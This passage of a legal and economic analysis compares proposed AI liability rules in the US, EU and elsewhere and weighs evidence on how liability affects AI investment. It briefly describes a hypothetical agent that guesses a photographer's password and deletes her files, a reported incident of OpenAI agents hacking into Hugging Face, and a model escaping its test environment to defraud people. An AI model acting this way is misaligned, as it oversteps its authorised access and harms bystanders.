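EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a state bill that would also make chatbot providers strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written two model bills for states to adopt. One would designate advanced models as products. The institute argues that developers exploit courts' uncertainty about whether models are products and use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses. Under the institute's text, several companies in the supply chain could each owe the victim full damages, but the developer would no longer count as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model.

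The institute's other bill would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for any catastrophe that results from developing, training or releasing them, even if the model has no defect. It declares these activities abnormally dangerous, a category that common law has long applied to activities such as blasting with explosives. Developers could not plead that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill would not cover models built for a single task in a restricted setting.

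### Bills that limit liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect AI developers when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes an error while using their AI. The patient could still sue the doctor. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the model's training data and how it evaluated the model, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate calls this protection immunity, but it is a safe harbour because it depends on disclosure. The bill would override most state claims over professional errors, but not those involving fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

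Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised on the bill, tentatively endorsed it but saw a loophole. A developer could accept the liability and keep its information secret, and the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit claims over much larger harms. It covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, cause at least $1 billion in property damage, or involve the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that, to be protected, a developer would have to show it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A negligent developer that had published its reports would therefore not be liable for a disaster, though it could still be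 liable for injuring one person. The protection applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

Under a House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, licensed private organisations would audit large developers twice a year. IAPP's *A view from DC* says those auditors would receive a liability shield. The shield would remove one reason for an auditor to be thorough, since a victim could not sue it for missing an obvious danger.

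### One deleted archive

Suppose a travel agency buys an AI agent and tells it to find cheaper suppliers. Although nobody told it to break in, the agent guesses the password to a freelance photographer's online storage and deletes her files to make room for its own. She loses client work worth $30,000, and restoring her family photographs costs another $2,000.

In California, she could sue both the agency and the developer for negligence. She might argue that the agency should have restricted the agent's internet access, or that the developer should have tested whether the agent would break into accounts. AB 316 stops them from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. But if both took reasonable care, she receives nothing. If she proves that either was careless, she could recover the whole $32,000, provided the court accepts lost data and income as recoverable harm.

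In the EU, if the agent reached the market after 9 December 2026, she could sue the developer without proving that it was careless. She should have little difficulty arguing that an agent that breaks into strangers' accounts is less safe than they are entitled to expect. The developer would have to compensate her for the family photographs but not for the client files, which are professional data. To recover the other $30,000, or to sue the agency, she would have to rely on national law and probably prove fault.

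Under the AI LEAD Act, the photographer could claim the full $32,000 from the developer, again without proving carelessness, if the court found the agent unreasonably dangerous. The bill's definition of a product's design includes unexpected behaviour, so the developer could not easily argue that the break-in was separate from the product it had sold. The court would dismiss the claim against the agency unless the developer could not pay. If the developer was bankrupt, the agency might owe the photographer the full amount. The agency would have a right to reclaim it from the developer, but the developer would have no money to repay it.

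These rules fit an actual incident in 2026 less well than they fit the photographer's case. A group of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The agents ran on models that OpenAI had not released. The European directive does not cover corporate victims or products that have not reached the market. The AI LEAD Act mentions harm to business in its headings but does not list companies among those who can sue, and it judges defects at the time of sale or distribution. Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on negligence or on a law like Hawley and Murphy's. The model bill on abnormally dangerous activities covers training before release, but only if the harm is catastrophic.

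### The mechanisms compared

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals below by early December 2026.

| Mechanism | Rule | Who can sue whom | What the claimant must show | Main defence or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Revised EU directive, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Individuals; manufacturer or importer | Defect, listed harm and causation, with help from disclosure and presumptions | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
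| Strict product liability | AI LEAD Act | Individuals and attorneys general; mainly the developer | Unreasonably dangerous defect and causation | Somebody else's substantial modification caused the harm |
| Strict liability for agents | CLAIM Act draft | Third parties; developer | Harm by an agent; carelessness not required | Reasonable care is no defence |
| Liability for unintended actions | SAFE AI Act draft | Third parties; developer | Harm from an action the developer did not intend | Covers only third parties |
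| Strict liability for dangerous activity | Future of Life Institute model bill | Victims of catastrophe; developer of an advanced model | Catastrophic harm and causation | Excludes single-task models |
| Negligence | California, with AB 316 in force | Anyone harmed; developer, modifier or user | Lack of ordinary care, foreseeable harm and causation | Ordinary care, but not the AI's autonomy |
| Negligence | Japan; common-law Canada | Anyone harmed; developer or user | Fault and causation | Reasonable care |
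| Duty of care | Senate draft | Government; developer of an advanced model | Failure to design against catastrophic risk | May give victims no claim |
| Liability for hacking | Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking victims and prosecutors; developer or operator | Recklessness or lack of reasonable limits, depending on the account | Covers only hacking |
| Loss of platform protection | Munich ruling; bills on Section 230 | Anyone with a claim under other law; company that generated the content | Whatever the other law requires | All defences under that law |
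| Safe harbour | RISE Act | Client sues the professional, not the developer | Professional's fault | Developer must disclose; fraud excluded |
| Safe harbour | Illinois SB 3444 | Victims of very large harms; developer | Grounds to defeat the developer's protection | No recklessness, and published safety reports |

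## Which findings carry over to AI developers

Most of the new AI liability rules are either not yet law or, like the revised European directive, too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on investment. Anyone predicting that effect now has to infer it from studies of cloud storage, internet forums and medical devices. The inference is reliable only to the extent that AI developers resemble the companies in those studies, and people disagree about which companies they resemble.

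### Ball's case for protecting developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies. He argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern the companies that build the most advanced models, but he limits the argument to misuse, where a customer uses a model to hurt someone else. Ball thinks a developer should face liability if its model escapes from the test environment and begins defrauding people.

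American law usually protects suppliers of basic technologies from suits over what their customers do. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. A power company can be liable for a fire started by a badly maintained line, but not for a crime someone commits using its electricity. Ball expects AI to underlie almost all other activity in the same way, so holding developers liable for every misuse would eventually mean holding them liable for whatever people use intelligence to do.

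Negligence law normally limits liability to harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Ball thinks this limit would fail for a machine with human-level intelligence, because it is hard to name a harm its developer could not have foreseen. He also worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards. A company can always take more precautions with a model it keeps on its own servers, so Ball expects any liability rule to work like strict liability for open-weight developers.

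Plaintiffs also prefer defendants with money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame. Judges and juries would also set the first safety standards, based on whichever cases reached them. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

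He proposes a safe harbour in place of misuse suits. The government would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers that chose to join one would undergo annual audits. In return, nobody could sue a developer over customers' misuse unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose this protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body. A legislature could also limit the safe harbour to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

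The comparison with telephones is weakest on knowledge and control. A telephone company carries a fraudster's words without listening to them, whereas a model on the developer's servers processes the fraudster's request and writes the words. Ball includes monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also notes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. His argument therefore supports protection from liability in exchange for supervision, but gives little support to unconditional immunity.

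Ball also overstates the problem of foreseeability. Negligence requires carelessness, so a developer that took reasonable care against a foreseeable misuse would not be liable. A court should ask whether releasing a model's weights was reasonable given the benefits, not whether a safer choice existed. But nobody knows how courts would answer, and Ball is right that this uncertainty is itself a problem.

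### Spier and Van Loo's case against immunity

Spier and Van Loo wrote about platforms, but much of their reasoning applies to an AI developer whose customers cause harm. They accept that the wrongdoer should pay first, because it costs a fraudster nothing to refrain from fraud, while a platform has to spend money to stop him. But online wrongdoers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and the platform may profit from them, as when it collects commission from a seller of dangerous toys. Spier and Van Loo conclude that the platform should often be liable for what the wrongdoer cannot pay.

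Spier and Van Loo's case for platform liability is strongest when the victims are bystanders. A platform that is dangerous to its users may lose them, but a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video cannot protect herself by closing her account. Even users may protect themselves badly, because they cannot see the risks or control their habits. Spier and Van Loo cite an estimate that self-control problems account for about 30% of social media use.

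Under one proposal, courts would ask what a platform could have prevented with the technology and money it had. Judging platforms by what they did in the past would reward companies for doing nothing, as the ruling in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* did. Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely by automated means, so large-scale screening is possible. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful accounts Facebook missed or how many harmless ones it closed.

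For most harms, Spier and Van Loo think negligence could give platforms enough reason to be careful at lower cost. They would consider strict liability for activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Their position is closer to California's current law than to the federal proposals for strict liability, unless AI agents turn out to be dangerous in that way.

Their treatment of innovation is less convincing. They rely mainly on the studies of research spending and damage caps to conclude that liability may well increase innovation, and they mention the fall in implant patents only in a footnote. They also point out that the oil, car and finance industries grew despite heavy liability, but nobody knows how fast those industries would have grown without it.

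Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that rising liability between 1967 and 1980 increased the number of small American corporations by about 20%. Their estimate has been cited to answer the worry about small companies, but they also describe small firms entering hazardous industries in large numbers, and some of those firms may have existed because they could not pay damages. An AI laboratory could do something similar by putting a risky agent into a subsidiary with few assets.

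Ball's best argument against Spier and Van Loo is that an audit can prevent harm, while a lawsuit comes afterwards and is expensive. All three accept that victims receive only about half of what defendants spend on such suits. The strongest objection to Ball's safe harbour is that a bystander injured through a certified developer's ordinary carelessness would get nothing from the developer, and nothing at all if the customer who misused the model had no money.

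### How much a platform should pay

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem. In the basic version, advertisers pay a platform for access to its users. Some advertisers are harmful, and the platform can find and remove them only by paying for audits.

In a hypothetical example of the model, a harmful advertiser gains $30 from reaching a user and has a 50% chance of doing $100 of damage. A safe advertiser gains $20 and has a 10% chance of doing the same damage. Neither can pay compensation. The platform charges $20, the most that safe advertisers will pay, and harmful ones pay it too. Each contact by a harmful advertiser causes $50 in expected damage and produces $30 in benefits, a net loss to society of $20.

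| Platform's payment per $100 of damage | Platform's expected gain from a harmful advertiser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | No audits |
| $80 | −$20 | The right amount of auditing |
| $100 | −$30 | Too much auditing |

With liability of $80, the platform loses the same amount as society does, so it audits as much as it should. Full liability of $100 makes the platform too strict, because the platform ignores the $10 that the harmful advertiser keeps after paying it. That conclusion depends on counting a wrongdoer's profit as a social benefit. A legislator who gave a fraudster's profit no weight would choose full liability.

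If advertisers could pay some of the damages, the platform would need less liability. Once their share of the damages passed $25, harmful advertisers would value the platform less than safe ones, so the platform could set a price that kept them out. If one advertiser in ten were harmful, it would choose to do so once that share reached about $29. In this model, a platform needs no liability of its own if its customers can pay enough of the damages.

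The model also shows why liability can increase safety but reduce investment. With one harmful advertiser in ten, liability of $80 makes the platform as safe as it should be but cuts its profit per advertiser from $20 to between about $9 and $11. Hua and Spier assume that the platform always makes enough to stay open, so their model cannot show whether anyone would have funded it in the first place.

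The choice between strict liability and negligence matters for the same reason. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that either standard can lead platforms to take the right precautions. But under strict liability the platform also pays for harm that its precautions fail to prevent. Strict liability would therefore probably reduce investment more than negligence would, even if both made the product equally safe.

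### When liability discourages other companies' inventions

A platform may pass its costs on to the companies that depend on it. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) models an online marketplace where brand owners decide whether to develop products and imitators may copy them, either legally or by infringing the brand owners' rights. Liability makes the marketplace remove more of the infringing copies, which should encourage brand owners to invent. But the marketplace may also change its commission.

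Suppose a new product earns its inventor $100 if nobody copies it and $60 if somebody does, before the marketplace takes its commission. If the marketplace removes one imitator in ten, the inventor expects $64, or about $54 after a 15% commission. If liability leads it to remove four in ten, the inventor expects $76, or about $65 after commission. But if the commission also rises to 30%, the inventor keeps only about $53, slightly less than before, despite facing less copying. In this example, liability encourages invention only if the commission stays below about 28%.

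In the 2026 version of the paper, Jeon and colleagues show that the commission can rise or fall, depending on how removals affect the number of sales. Whether innovation rises also depends on how strongly innovators and buyers attract one another to the marketplace.

An AI developer is in a similar position when other companies build applications on its model. If it raises its prices to cover the cost of lawsuits, fewer applications may be worth building, and the loss would fall on start-ups that nobody had sued. A study that counted only the developer's own funding would miss that loss.

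Higher prices can also drive away harmless customers while harmful ones stay. Spier and Van Loo describe a model of gun sales in which criminals will pay more than hunters, so a price increase meant to cover damages mostly deters hunters. An AI developer that added $10 to a $20 subscription might lose a student and keep a fraudster who earned thousands of dollars from the service. Liability works better if the developer can identify fraudsters than if it can only charge everyone more.

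### Users' acts and the model's own mistakes

The platform studies are about liability for what users did, so they are most relevant to AI when a customer is the wrongdoer. The studies of manufacturers are more relevant when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent deletes a stranger's files.

| AI case | Closest earlier evidence | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses a hosted model for fraud | Laws on platforms, such as FOSTA and NetzDG | The model composes the harmful text |
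| A chatbot gives its user dangerous advice | Damage caps and lawsuits over medical devices | The developer can change the product after the sale |
| An agent damages a stranger's property | Product liability to bystanders | The agent chooses some of its own actions |
| A customer misuses an open-weight model | Suppliers of plastic for implants | The model may be the developer's main business |

Whether liability is predicted to help or hurt AI innovation can depend on which industry AI is compared to. Masnick's platform figures suggest that liability deters investment, while in the study of damage caps, lower liability was associated with fewer device patents. An argument against strict liability for defective chatbots that cites FOSTA relies on a law about a different kind of harm.

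The device result may not carry over fully either. Doctors who feared lawsuits wanted safer devices, and inventors responded to that demand. The AI LEAD Act would normally remove the business using an AI system from the case, so the business would have less reason to pay for a safer system. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds a related problem in a model of online retail, where sellers invest less in safety when the platform shares liability with them. Holding an AI developer liable could likewise make its business customers less careful.

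### Can the developer prevent the harm?

A liability rule costs a company much less when it can prevent the harm cheaply. If the hypothetical start-up can avoid $1.5 million in extra expected judgments by spending $300,000 on testing, the rule costs it only $300,000.

The developer of a hosted model can prevent harm in many ways, such as watching for suspicious requests, closing accounts and correcting the model. An open-weight developer loses most of these options once it publishes the model, so its position is closer to DuPont's as a supplier to implant makers. But DuPont could give up those sales at little cost. An AI developer that depends on its models would be more likely to stop publishing weights or to refuse customers in risky fields such as medicine. Either response could stop other people's projects, even if investment in the developer did not fall.

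### Customers and outsiders

Customers can refuse to buy a product they consider dangerous. In Hua and Spier's version of the model for retail platforms, liability changes neither the platform's safety effort nor its profit if buyers can see that effort and take all the harm into account. The platform recovers the extra damages it pays because buyers pay more for a product that comes with compensation.

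Third parties pay the developer nothing, so compensating them brings in no extra revenue. A liability bill that covers only third parties should therefore improve safety more, and cost investors more, than one that gives the same amount to well-informed customers. Most customers fall somewhere between these two groups, since few people can judge how often a chatbot will be wrong.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) reports that many companies offering AI legal help disclaim liability in their terms of service. These terms may prevent a customer from suing, but they do not normally bind anyone else the product injures.

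### Developers that cannot pay

Amir and colleagues argue that start-ups offering legal advice from AI are often judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the damages they would owe, because a small company can serve thousands of people and make the same mistake for all of them. Suppose a start-up has $2 million in assets and 10,000 users, and each year there is a 1% chance of an error that costs every user $5,000, or $50 million. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the company can lose only its $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000. It has no financial reason to buy a $100,000 test that would prevent the error, even though the test would prevent expected harm worth five times its price.

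Liability law alone should therefore have little effect on investment in such a company or on its safety. Amir and colleagues propose insurance as the remedy. An insurer covering the full $50 million would charge at least $500,000 a year, though it could charge much less if the company bought the test. Users could also collect from the insurer. But the start-up would now pay for a risk it had previously left to its users, so compulsory insurance could reduce investment much more than the liability rule alone.

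AI developers might have trouble affording or even finding insurance for as long as the law remains unsettled. Ball points out that in the 1980s, American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance, or could not get it at all, because insurers could not predict how courts would rule.

A very large laboratory can pay for ordinary injuries, but not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. For harms of that size, strict liability gives it no more reason to take care than the threat of bankruptcy does. This weakens both the case for relying on liability alone to prevent catastrophes and the claim that unlimited damages would frighten shareholders without limit.

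### Start-ups and large laboratories

Most of the investment studies counted venture deals, often small ones. A fixed cost that would ruin a start-up, such as the half a million dollars a year for SoundCloud's complaints team, matters little to a company that spends billions on computing. The results therefore apply more to small companies that build AI products than to the laboratories that train the largest models.

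Large laboratories are more exposed in other ways, because they have assets worth suing for and thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one defect can produce many claims. They more closely resemble the established device makers that patients sued. Those companies kept up their research during litigation but launched fewer products. If AI laboratories behaved the same way, litigation would delay their releases but hardly change their investment figures.

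### Moving abroad

When companies can avoid a law by moving, the fall in local investment overstates the worldwide loss, because some of that investment moves elsewhere. Moving offices would do little to help an AI developer avoid the revised European product liability directive, which covers products sold in the EU and lets victims sue the importer. To avoid the directive, the developer would have to give up its European customers.

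In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that large companies would rather comply with Europe's AI rules than lose such a big market. They also expected some companies to sell the compliant version elsewhere, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Their forecast mainly concerned the EU's safety regulation, but the same incentives apply to liability for a product's design.

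If the law changes behaviour on both sides of the Atlantic, a comparison of European and American developers could find no difference and so miss the law's effect. Researchers have the same problem with the GDPR.

Enforcement is a bigger problem than relocation. An American victim can sue a Chinese developer in principle, but may not be able to collect damages. Ball's Manus example suggests that liability could burden companies within reach of American courts more than their foreign rivals. None of the platform studies tested this, because they compared where companies raised money, not which defendants paid.

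### Lower liability and clearer law

Many of the earlier legal changes affected both how much liability companies faced and how predictable it was. The Cablevision ruling held that remote recording was lawful, which reduced companies' liability and settled a disputed question. The GDPR added duties and, at first, confusion about what they required. If investment responded, one cannot tell whether the amount of liability or its predictability caused the response.

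The difference between clearer and heavier liability matters because an AI law can bring both at once. A rule that developers always pay when their agents break into a computer would be strict but easy to understand. Leaving the question to negligence law may cost developers less on average, but nobody knows how much. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) argues that prolonged uncertainty can harm innovation as much as excessive strictness, but it does not measure either effect.

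They also note that some machine-learning systems behave in ways nobody could have foreseen, so victims may be unable to recover anything under existing law. Ball fears the opposite problem, that courts will treat every misuse of AI as foreseeable. Both outcomes are possible in different cases, so there is good reason to doubt any single estimate of how liability would affect AI investment.

### Direct evidence on AI

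None of the event studies, funding comparisons or investor surveys described so far measures how investors respond to liability for harm done by AI. The closest is the 2025 poll on British AI investment for CCIA's research arm, but it asked about a copyright exception. The economic models and the papers by Ball and by Spier and Van Loo give reasons to expect an effect but don't measure one.

Researchers could use several recent events to test whether the findings carry over to AI developers. The European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive in 2025, and an American court let a product liability claim against Character.AI proceed the same year. Researchers could check whether the share prices of listed AI companies moved unexpectedly on those days. The results would be hard to interpret for a company like Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. It could be more informative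 to compare funding for start-ups that sell agents or companion chatbots with funding for AI start-ups in less risky businesses.

Surveys should include the businesses that buy AI as well as investors. A hospital might buy more AI if the developer had to pay for defects, and that extra demand could make up for some of the developer's legal costs. A survey of investors alone would record only the costs.

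Insurers' prices would be the most useful evidence. A premium covers expected damages plus the insurer's expenses and profit, and the insurer loses money if it estimates the damages too low. Five years of premiums at $300,000 a year would use up the $1.5 million that the hypothetical start-up had left to cover legal risk. Exclusions matter just as much, because a low premium on a policy that excludes autonomous actions is weak evidence of what it costs to insure an agent. Insurers may already have such data, but a proposal like Amir and colleagues' is no substitute for it.

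### Applying the platform range to an AI bill

Suppose a country's AI start-ups raise $10 billion a year, and its parliament is considering strict liability for harm done by AI agents. A lobbyist takes Masnick's finding that new duties reduced investment in platforms by 15.2% to 73.4%, and announces that the bill would cost the country between $1.5 billion and $7.3 billion a year. For that prediction to mean anything, all of these assumptions would have to hold:

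- The platform laws caused the declines that Masnick measured.
- The two percentages mark the limits of the likely effect. In fact they are separate results, probably from different countries, and the effect of an AI bill could fall outside them.
- Investors fear liability for an agent's actions as much as liability for users' posts.
- The bill would add as much liability as the platform laws did. AI developers can already be sued for negligence, so strict liability would mainly change cases in which the developer was careful or the victim could not prove otherwise.
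- Agent developers could not prevent harm more cheaply than platforms could.
- Customers would not pay more for an agent that came with a right to compensation.
- AI start-ups can pay damages, and buy insurance, about as easily as the platforms could.
- The bill would make the law neither clearer nor less clear than the platform laws did.
- The mix of small and large funding rounds is similar, and agents make up the whole AI industry. If they attracted only a fifth of the money, the same percentages would give a loss of $0.3 billion to $1.5 billion.
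- Investment would have stayed at $10 billion without the bill.
- The effect would last. Masnick compared periods of a few years at most, and one of his figures may come from a projection.
- Start-ups could not escape by moving, and foreign rivals selling in the country would face the same rule.
- Money withdrawn from these start-ups would not go to other AI companies, at home or abroad. This matters if the lobbyist is talking about innovation in general.

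Even the lobbyist's lowest estimate of the loss rests on a faulty assumption about cause. Its 15.2% figure appears to be the fall in American early-stage funding after FOSTA, but funding fell more in Europe. Relative to Europe, American companies raised about 30% more than expected. Attributing that difference to FOSTA would turn the lowest estimate into a $3 billion gain, which is not credible either.

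A more useful estimate would calculate the cost of liability from the expected number of injuries, the share that present law already compensates, the cost of preventing the rest, and an insurer's quotation for what remained. Each of those numbers would be uncertain, but they would concern AI agents.

### More investment and more welfare

Even a perfect forecast of investment would not show whether the bill was a good idea. Spier and Van Loo give an example in which harmful content earns a platform 10, benefits users by 15 and costs other people 40. Society loses 15 overall, but a platform that faces no liability keeps the content because it earns 10. If liability ended that business, investment would fall but society would be better off.

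If the platform instead earns 30 from the same content, its earnings and the users' benefit of 15 total 45, so society gains 5 after the harm of 40. A platform that had to pay the full 40 would remove the content, and society would lose that gain. Spier and Van Loo suggest damages of 25, the harm minus the benefit to users. The platform would then keep the content if it earned 30 and remove it if it earned 10. The loss of either business would look the same in investment data.

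This example provides the best economic argument for Ball's position. If AI benefits many people who never pay the developer, full damages could discourage developers from building worthwhile models. But the example supports lower damages, not zero, and only where the benefits to people who don't pay are large. Courts would struggle to estimate those benefits, and lower damages would leave some victims without full compensation.

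Jeon and colleagues find that if liability reduces innovation, the marketplace, inventors, imitators and buyers in their model are all worse off. This result looks more favourable to the investment argument, but the model assumes that infringing goods do not harm their buyers and that nobody outside the marketplace is hurt. The result may apply to a shop selling AI-generated designs, but it does not apply to an agent that hacks a stranger's computer, because the model omits the stranger's loss.

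A legislature could also compensate victims outside the courts. Ball reports that the American vaccine scheme passes about 85% of its money to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary litigation. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a similar fund for AI, funded at least partly by the industry, for claims that are very hard to win in court. A fund could pay victims quickly without proof of fault. But if every developer contributed the same amount, a careless one would save nothing by taking more care, so the fund would need to charge developers according to the harm their systems cause.
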